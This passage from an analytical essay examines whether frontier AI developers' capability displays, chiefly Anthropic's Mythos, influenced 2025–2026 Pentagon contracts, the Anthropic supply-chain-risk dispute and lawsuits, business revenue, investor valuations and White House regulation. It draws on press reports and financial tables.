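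### The 2025 contracts

In June 2025, OpenAI started its public-sector programme, OpenAI for Government, with a pilot project for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By mid-July, the office had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025).

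The four companies had publicised their models in different ways, yet the Pentagon offered them all the same maximum award. If alarming displays had driven the awards, the company with the most alarming ones would probably have done better than the others. But the whole field's announcements may have impressed the Pentagon, and it may have chosen several companies to avoid relying on one.

The contract text gives the critics more support. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes a requirement that the companies provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The contracts describe frontier developers as having "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and state the hope that their help will let the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".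 The companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and to brief it on likely future uses of their models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for buying AI.

So the Pentagon made the companies selling it AI its advisers on the technology's dangers as well as its uses. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasts frontier developers had so far offered had little evidence behind them and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She called self-reporting a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment instead.

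Her point about the conflict holds even if every forecast is accurate, because a company that predicts a grave threat from the next generation of models is also predicting demand for those models. But the Pentagon has a sound reason to ask developers for forecasts, since they see their unreleased models before anyone else and an outside assessor can't test a model that is still in training. The contracts require forecasts but don't include them, so readers can't tell from the contracts whether the companies exaggerated. The contracts also predate Mythos by nine months, and the Pentagon may have wanted the companies' advice simply because those companies build the models.

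### The break with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had the best position of the four. It had supplied models for the government's classified networks since June 2024. In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described Claude as the only model available on the military's classified systems. Claude reached those systems through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces.

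Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. It also reports that relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had worsened over the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because the Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

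On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation bars a supplier from defence work and discourages contractors from using it, and the government had previously reserved it for foreign companies. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It also said the law let Hegseth restrict only the use of Claude in defence work, not contractors' other business with the company. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

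Hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand, Altman took the opening and announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the classified networks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the agreement rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still permits any use the government considers legal.

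The same article describes a contract document calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. Even as a draft, it shows that the buyer wanted a capable model that rarely refuses instructions.

This complicates the theory that a restricted release is good advertising to militaries. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous shows that the model is powerful, but also that the company intends to decide who may use it and for what. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for seeking that control. In the memorandum behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's refusal of the new terms and its ability to change the model's guardrails, and raised concerns that Anthropic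 might make its software stop working.

By early May the Pentagon had signed agreements for its classified networks with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and OpenAI (Hashim, 2026, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*). In September Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leader changes every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He is worried about falling behind, as the theory predicts, but he responds by buying from many suppliers, so no single company gains much from displaying its model's capabilities.

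### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation". She set aside the designation made under the narrower law. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that she left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company for offering those terms.

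On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to stop it working. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

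Press reports from early September that a judge had overturned "the designation" therefore describe only half of the dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

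The two courts also disagree about whether Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because of its public warnings. The California judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting regulation.

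### Mythos and the way back in

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban. Later that month the White House was talking to the company about how federal agencies might use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Agencies had been asking the White House budget office whether they could use it. While the litigation continued, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could sell to the rest of the government. The Energy and Treasury departments had an obvious use for Mythos, since they help protect the power grid and the financial system from attack.

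One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". The official added, "They're succeeding." This is the most direct evidence that an alarming display influenced a government. It fits the timing and comes from someone with no wish to flatter the company. The official was guessing about Anthropic's motives, but an insider is well placed to notice which colleagues have become more receptive.

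A second official's remarks in the same article suggest otherwise. The official said that all the intelligence agencies already used Anthropic and that every department except Defense wanted to. If so, Mythos increased demand that already existed. At the height of the February dispute, before the Mythos announcement, a defence official told Axios that talks continued only because "these guys are that good".

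It also matters whether agencies were persuaded by the public announcement or by the model itself. Anthropic had been briefing US officials on Mythos privately, and intelligence agencies can test a model themselves. The publicity probably mattered more to civilian departments, which are less likely to have had such briefings. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an equally capable model that a company had offered to agencies without publicity, and no such case is on record.

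Axios' *Scoop* cites two sources who said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos in April. One of them said others in the department were using it too. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Also in April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive.

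How the NSA used the model is less certain. Axios could not establish this in April, though other organisations with access were mostly using the model to search their own systems for flaws. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos for attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If the report is right, Anthropic was working closely with part of the same department that had expelled it.

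None of this gave the company a secure place in government. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June agencies were eager to use the model, but the White House had not said whether they could. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to its successor, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By 1 July, the administration had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

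Anthropic continued to seek business from civilian agencies. Alder (2026), in *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, reports that Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's new head of public-sector business, was promoting its latest general model to them in September. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude by late October, and weekly users of its government version had risen about eightfold since February.

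The Mythos launch isn't needed to explain why Anthropic's government users rose eightfold in eight months despite a presidential ban, because the whole company was growing quickly. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* estimates that its annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion in February. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that it had passed $65 billion by July, more than a fourfold increase in five months. Court rulings also contributed, since civilian agencies could keep buying only because judges had blocked the ban.

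### What the contracts are worth

The direct revenue from the 2025 awards is tiny. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If the Pentagon paid the whole $200 million in a single year, the share would be:

$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4%

Spread over the contract's two years, the share is at most 0.2% a year, because the ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend. The contracts mattered somewhat more when the companies were smaller. In February 2026, the full sum equalled 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

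A newer deal could be worth more. On 27 October the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed with Anthropic on a 40% discount that also covers state and local governments. Anthropic cites an estimate that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the normal price, governments would pay the other 60%, or $1.5 billion. Even if they spent it all within one year, it would be 2.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. The $1.5 billion is a projection rather than an award, because agencies don't have to buy a minimum amount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

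The biggest military software agreements have gone to Palantir, which is not a frontier developer. In July 2025 the US Army gave it an agreement worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. The table includes a contract of that size to show what a frontier developer would gain from winning one.

| Government spending | Amount in one year | Compared with annualised revenue of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
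| 2025 award, spread over two years | $0.1 billion | OpenAI, $50 billion | 0.2% |
| 2025 award, all in one year | $0.2 billion | OpenAI, $50 billion | 0.4% |
| 2025 award, all in one year | $0.2 billion | Anthropic in February 2026, $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Spending implied by the GSA discount | $1.5 billion | Anthropic in July 2026, $65 billion | 2.3% |
| A contract as large as Palantir's with the Army | $1 billion | OpenAI, $50 billion | 2% |
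| A tenth of the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems | $1.3 billion | OpenAI, $50 billion | 2.7% |

Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at about 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic, compared with 54% for Palantir and 92.5% for the arms maker Lockheed Martin. He also found that OpenAI advertised for defence sales staff with revenue targets of just over $2 million a year, which is small for a company with billions in sales.

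The strongest reply is that companies are looking ahead to future military sales. The Pentagon budgeted $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems combined for 2026. But much of a budget like the 2026 request would go to drones and other hardware, and the developers' other revenue is also growing quickly, so military sales would have to grow even faster to increase their share. On present figures, a company that designed its displays mainly to win military revenue would be aiming them at customers who provide very little of its income.

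### Protection and status

Even a small contract may be valuable. Dubach thinks government work gives AI companies steady income over several years and a seal of approval that impresses commercial buyers. He also expects it to lock the customer in, because staff need security clearances, which take 243 days on average, and because replacing a system on a classified network is so hard that switching costs become "close to prohibitive".

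The Anthropic dispute has since weakened the last of these claims, because the military replaced its only classified model within months. Six months after the removal order, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, and that the work running on Palantir's targeting and intelligence system had moved months earlier. He claimed that users there liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had led the fight against Anthropic and had every reason to call the change a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed the limits of the military's platform more than the models on it.

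Political protection is the larger potential benefit. A company that the armed forces depend on might expect the government to treat it gently. Anthropic had as good a claim to that treatment as any AI company, but it received a presidential ban. In June, as the White House restricted Anthropic's newest models, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the company was hurting itself most by fighting the government, and predicted that they would make up within days and quarrel again within weeks.

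Anthropic told a court that the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. This estimate is many times the value of the contract because contractors and other cautious customers might leave too. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high figure because it was asking for urgent relief, and the growth in its revenue since then makes large losses hard to see. But companies have also warned investors about the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that in May the design-software company Figma told investors the dispute might harm its sales to government, since it had built AI features on Claude. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to Nolan's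 *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Mythos seems to have given Anthropic access to the administration. Amodei got a meeting with two of its most powerful people while another part of it was fighting him in court, and some officials wanted the dispute settled so that they could use the model. For a company in Anthropic's position, that access could easily be worth more than $200 million. But it did not remove the designation or prevent the restrictions in June, so "protection" is too strong a word.

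### The refusal as a test

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is hard to explain if its displays were aimed mainly at military customers. It could have kept the Pentagon as a customer by accepting one clause, and OpenAI showed within hours that a company could sign a deal and still say it had kept its principles. Anthropic also knew it might lose more than the contract, because a week before the refusal Pentagon officials were already threatening to make their other suppliers drop Claude.

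In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, a March essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best models are now nearly interchangeable, with users preferring the top one to its closest competitors only about six times in ten. They argue that branding therefore matters a great deal, and that Anthropic sells itself as the moral and trustworthy supplier. They write that its stand against the Pentagon was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts", and they call it admirable but "primarily posturing". They point out that Anthropic knew what kind of customer it was taking on when it accepted the $200 million deal and the partnership with Palantir.

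The journalist Barbara Booth reports that Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps the day after the ban. The Pentagon's quick move to other suppliers supports the claim that the models are interchangeable. The claim fits the following months less well, as agencies wanted Mythos in April because they did not think they could get the same thing elsewhere.

If they are right that Anthropic gained by losing the Pentagon, then the customers it most wanted to impress were businesses and consumers, and the theory that the displays are "aimed above all at" armies is wrong, at least for Anthropic. It is hard to hold both that the company frightens people to win military contracts and that it gives up military contracts to win people's trust. Someone could defend both claims by saying that the company takes whichever course pays better at the time, but then accepting the contract in 2025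 and refusing the new terms in 2026 both count as marketing, and it becomes hard to say what Anthropic could have done that wouldn't.

Anthropic's leaders also couldn't be sure that refusing would be good for business. On 26 February they could guess that some customers would admire them, but they couldn't know that a judge would block most of the ban or that business customers would stay. Schneier and Sanders weighed the benefit to Anthropic's brand against the lost contracts, but the company was also risking its business with every firm that sells to the Pentagon, including some of the world's largest software buyers.

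However, Anthropic objected to only two uses of its models, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether it wants military customers in general. The company said it had "every intention" of continuing to support American forces, and it was supplying the NSA within two months.

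## Tracing the effect on business customers and investors

Governments supply only a few percent of a frontier developer's revenue, so if alarming displays bring in money, they probably do so through business customers and investors. Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it earns most of its money from businesses and sold shares to the public seven months after it announced Mythos.

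### Why danger might attract a company

The more frightening Mythos is, the more a bank needs it, whereas consumers can avoid products that frighten them. If the model can break into the bank's systems, an attacker with a similar model will eventually be able to as well, so the bank wants to search its own software first.

The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an essay on a marketing firm's site, sums up the critics' argument as "Danger is a power claim". A buyer who has heard many vendors boast may find a warning more believable, because it seems to go against the vendor's interest. Restricting access also makes the model scarce, and a company without access may worry that its competitors are better protected.

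Investors are buying a share of future revenue. The financial-data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue would have to grow five- to sevenfold. An impressive display of capabilities could therefore be valuable to the company even if it led to no sales this year. If it raised investors' estimates of all future profits by a tenth, the company would be worth roughly $97 billion more.

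But a product's danger can also lower those estimates, since it brings accidents, lawsuits and restrictions. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" while speaking to the podcaster Ashlee Vance in April 2026. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the Mythos launch "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He acknowledged that some safety concerns are real, but said some people in tech use them to justify keeping AI within a small group. He said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

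The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic built the hazard and also offered the protection. But the flaws Mythos found were already in other people's software, where an attacker with a different tool might have found them. Anthropic was also giving participants $100 million in credit, not charging them that amount.

OpenAI was also planning a restricted rollout for a product with advanced cybersecurity abilities, Nolan (2026) reported on 10 April in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. By June, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to such models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Altman could still be right about Anthropic, since both companies might have been marketing. But OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer with a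 strong hacking model has reasons to restrict it even if its chief executive scorns fear-based marketing.

### What Glasswing was worth to Anthropic

Three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. For a company selling business software, these partners are nearly ideal customers and resellers, but much of the world's software would also be hard to secure without them.

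Mythos cost participants five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.7. The credits came to about $2 million per organisation if divided evenly among the launch partners and the 40 or so other organisations. If participants had spent another $100 million of their own, that would have equalled less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Direct sales were therefore minor, and any large commercial benefit had to come through Anthropic's reputation and its relationships with these companies.

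Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, thought there was such a benefit. He told Nolan that working closely with industry "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* reports that Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners in June.

Another explanation for the restricted release is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs told Nolan that he shared the company's worries about misuse but thought "a resource limitation" was also a factor. Schneier made a similar point to the *Financial Times*, according to AI Directory. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that this suspicion had grown by May as Anthropic's services became less reliable.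 Anthropic said safety was its only motive.

The high price fits a shortage of computers, because charging more reduces demand, but it also fits a model that costs more to run. The later release doesn't show whether safety or capacity had held Mythos back, because both obstacles had shrunk by then. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, on 9 June, and told Fortune (2026) that it now had more confidence in those safeguards. It had also already rented a large data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. If capacity was the main constraint in April, withholding Mythos cost Anthropic much less than Wiblin supposed.

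### Displays, fundraising and revenue in 2026

The table lists the main displays and warnings alongside the companies' finances. The fundraising figures come from two minor outlets, Particle News for Anthropic and Your AI Reference (2026) for OpenAI. The listing figures come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

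| 2026 | Displays and warnings | Money |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic launches Claude Code Security, a tool that finds flaws in code (20th) | Annualised revenue: Anthropic $14 billion, OpenAI $25 billion |
| March | A leak reveals that Mythos exists (27th) | OpenAI raises $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos (7th) | Anthropic's annualised revenue has reached $30 billion |
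| May | Glasswing continues | Anthropic raises $65 billion at about $965 billion; annualised revenue reaches $47 billion |
| June | Both companies warn about the pace of AI; Anthropic releases Fable 5 (9th) | Both companies file confidentially for stock-market listings |
| September | Both chief executives call their best models dangerous | Anthropic ends a quarter with revenue of about $17 billion |
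| October | OpenAI releases its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (6th) | Anthropic publishes its prospectus (26th) |
| November | Rumours spread of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion and lists at about $1.5 trillion (19th); OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion |

Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion before Mythos to $965 billion less than two months after it, but this is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because much of the revenue growth came before the announcement. Nolan reported on 10 April that the $30 billion revenue figure implied growth of 58% in March alone, and the leak on 27 March came too late to explain much of that. Annualised revenue grew by another 57% over April and May together, so growth slowed after Mythos.

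Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, which leaves $11.5 billion of the first-half total for the second quarter. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that puts nine-month revenue at $33.24 billion, so third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion. Revenue therefore grew about 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mythos may have helped in the second quarter, but even if sales had stayed at their early-April pace, revenue that quarter would have been about $7.5 billion, over 50% more than in the first quarter.

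Investors did not pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue after Mythos, either:

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

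Anthropic's ratio fell, whereas one would expect it to rise if Mythos had inflated investors' hopes far beyond the company's actual sales. OpenAI had the highest ratio when the best-known model it had withheld was still GPT-2. This is only a rough test, because the two companies calculate annualised revenue differently and ratios usually fall as companies grow, so Anthropic's might have fallen further without Mythos.

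### Why timing proves little

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies had issued warnings, released new models and filed to go public within two weeks in June. In September, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that made a similar observation about the chief executives' latest warnings, which came just when the companies needed fresh capital.

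Such coincidences are common when displays are common. Suppose a company makes 12 notable displays a year, on dates that have nothing to do with its finances. The chance that a given fundraising date falls within two weeks of at least one display is:

1 − (1 − 28/365)^12 ≈ 62%

With 24 displays a year, the chance is about 85%. But companies choose their dates, so a better test is whether displays are more frequent around fundraising than at other times. That would require a complete list of displays, including those forgotten because nothing happened afterwards. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and if its warnings have been that steady, some were bound to come just before the listing.

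Displays and fundraising can also share a cause. A better model gives a company something to announce, brings in customers and makes investors more willing to pay. Fundraising also leads to displays, since a company that has just raised billions spends much of it on computers and has a stronger model to show a few months later.

### How share prices responded

Share prices are better evidence because they can move within minutes of an announcement, before much else has happened. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. on 20 February, and security companies' shares began falling within minutes. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike lost nearly 17% in its worst four days since 2022, while Okta lost 13% and Zscaler 11%. The four-day losses are weaker evidence than the initial drop because they may also reflect other news. For example,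 Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of Palo Alto Networks' loss to poor results earlier that week.

The shares fell again on 27 March after the leak about Mythos. By mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). The S&P 500 fell by about 1% that day, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026). Subtracting that market-wide fall from CrowdStrike's suggests that the news accounted for about 4.4 percentage points. The leak came from a human error in Anthropic's publishing system, so investors were reacting to an unintentional display.

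Both episodes show that investors treat news of Anthropic's abilities as important, but not that alarm caused the falls. Stocks fell at least as much after Claude Code Security, an ordinary product for defenders, as after the leak about a dangerous model. Investors may simply have expected Anthropic to take the security companies' customers. Analysts disagreed with that expectation at the time. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that the bank Berenberg called the abilities under discussion "not new in principle", and that the investment firm Stephens thought models like Mythos might increase the need for security. Eleven days after the leak, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners.

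Anthropic's own shares only began trading on 19 November. They closed that day 17% above the $83 offer price, although US indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They then fell into the $70s in a wider sell-off. By 30 November they had reached $107, up 36% in five days, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to announce a discovery in encryption. Based on the number of shares implied by the listing, that rise added about half a trillion dollars to the company's market value.

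The rise in Anthropic's share price is the most striking sign that a display can move investors, though it happened before Anthropic had displayed anything. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes much of the rise to the rumours but says many factors contributed. Shares also often recover after a sell-off. Anthropic had already collected the money from its listing, so the higher price mainly enriched existing shareholders, though it would make future fundraising cheaper.

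The shares rose to a record $123.18 on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) notes that investors were also weighing a statement from US agencies that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The shares kept rising after officials had played down the danger, perhaps because investors wanted evidence that the models were powerful and were relieved to get it without a disaster. Some security companies' shares also rose this time, which fits Stephens's view better than the falls in February and March did.

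### Buyers whom alarm might put off

In October 2024, while Anthropic was reportedly seeking new investment, its CEO, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. The essay counts against the idea that AI companies need to frighten investors, but not against the idea that they need to impress them, since it still claimed that AI would be enormously powerful.

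Investors may even prefer less alarm. The State of AI relays a report by Newport that some investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. The essay argues that danger appeals to people who want to feel like early adopters but "sells terribly" to a procurement officer, who could lose his job for choosing a reckless vendor. Shakarian's security chiefs and this procurement officer may work for the same company, and neither account includes data on what such people bought.

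Anthropic can't afford to lose many business customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing commitments are fixed. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

Safety measures can also annoy customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all users' data for 30 days, citing safety, even for businesses to which it had promised no retention. The analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that such data is commercially valuable and that Anthropic's safety policies tend to suit its business, though he thinks the company believes in them. The data policy may have reduced sales, since Mowshowitz mentions it among the reasons for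 the weak third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI.

Another, simpler explanation for Anthropic's success with businesses is that it focused on them early. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its lead largely to that decision. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers, conducted five months before Mythos, in which Anthropic already had 40% of corporate spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. Menlo Ventures, the venture-capital firm that ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic, so the exact share should be treated with some caution.

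SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, somewhat more than Anthropic's initial $81.3 billion. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, but investors clearly don't need a frightening model to invest that much.

OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests that even the most impressive displays of capability may not increase sales. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was among the most celebrated results any AI company had produced, yet *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its annualised revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is also a short time to sign large corporate contracts, and a company choosing software for its accounts department may not care much about a proof in theoretical computer science.

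## Tracing whether displays lead to regulation

Government decisions are easier to trace than sales, because officials announce them on a known date and usually give a reason. A capability display could lead to regulation by convincing officials that a danger is real and close. Four checks help to tell whether one did:

1. What was the policy before the display? A reversal calls for an explanation more than a continuation does.
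2. What reason did officials give? If they named a model, that is better evidence than general talk of risk.
3. What was already under way? A display can speed up an existing plan but can't have started it.
4. What else happened in between? An accident, a competitor's model or an approaching election can lead to the same rule.

Even when all four point to a display, officials may have reacted to private briefings, such as those Anthropic gave on Mythos, rather than to the public announcement. "Regulation" can also refer to very different measures. In the United States in 2026, it could mean an executive order that companies were free to ignore, an export ban on one company's products, or a request that another company wait.

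### Policy before Mythos

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to test their models for safety and report on those with potential military uses. Weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that Trump also signed orders in January and December 2025 promoting American leadership in AI, as part of a wider effort to speed up adoption and reduce regulatory burdens.

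This makes the first check unusually clear, because an administration that opposed AI regulation on principle was unlikely to start regulating without a specific cause. Warnings alone had not persuaded it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Trump still revoked Biden's AI order.

### April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Around the end of the month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security concerns that Mythos and other advanced models raised. On 4 May *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. The options included a formal government review, though some officials wanted the government to have only early access to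 the models, without the power to block a release.

Two days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly described the stricter version. He said the White House was studying a process under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) cites Mythos as the example of a model the system would cover.

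Within a month of the display, a senior official had therefore proposed the opposite of the 2025 policy, for reasons that matched the display. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points to a likely route for the influence. It mentions the "outsized" role that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly played in shaping AI policy since Mythos. Bessent was one of the two people Amodei met at the White House in April.

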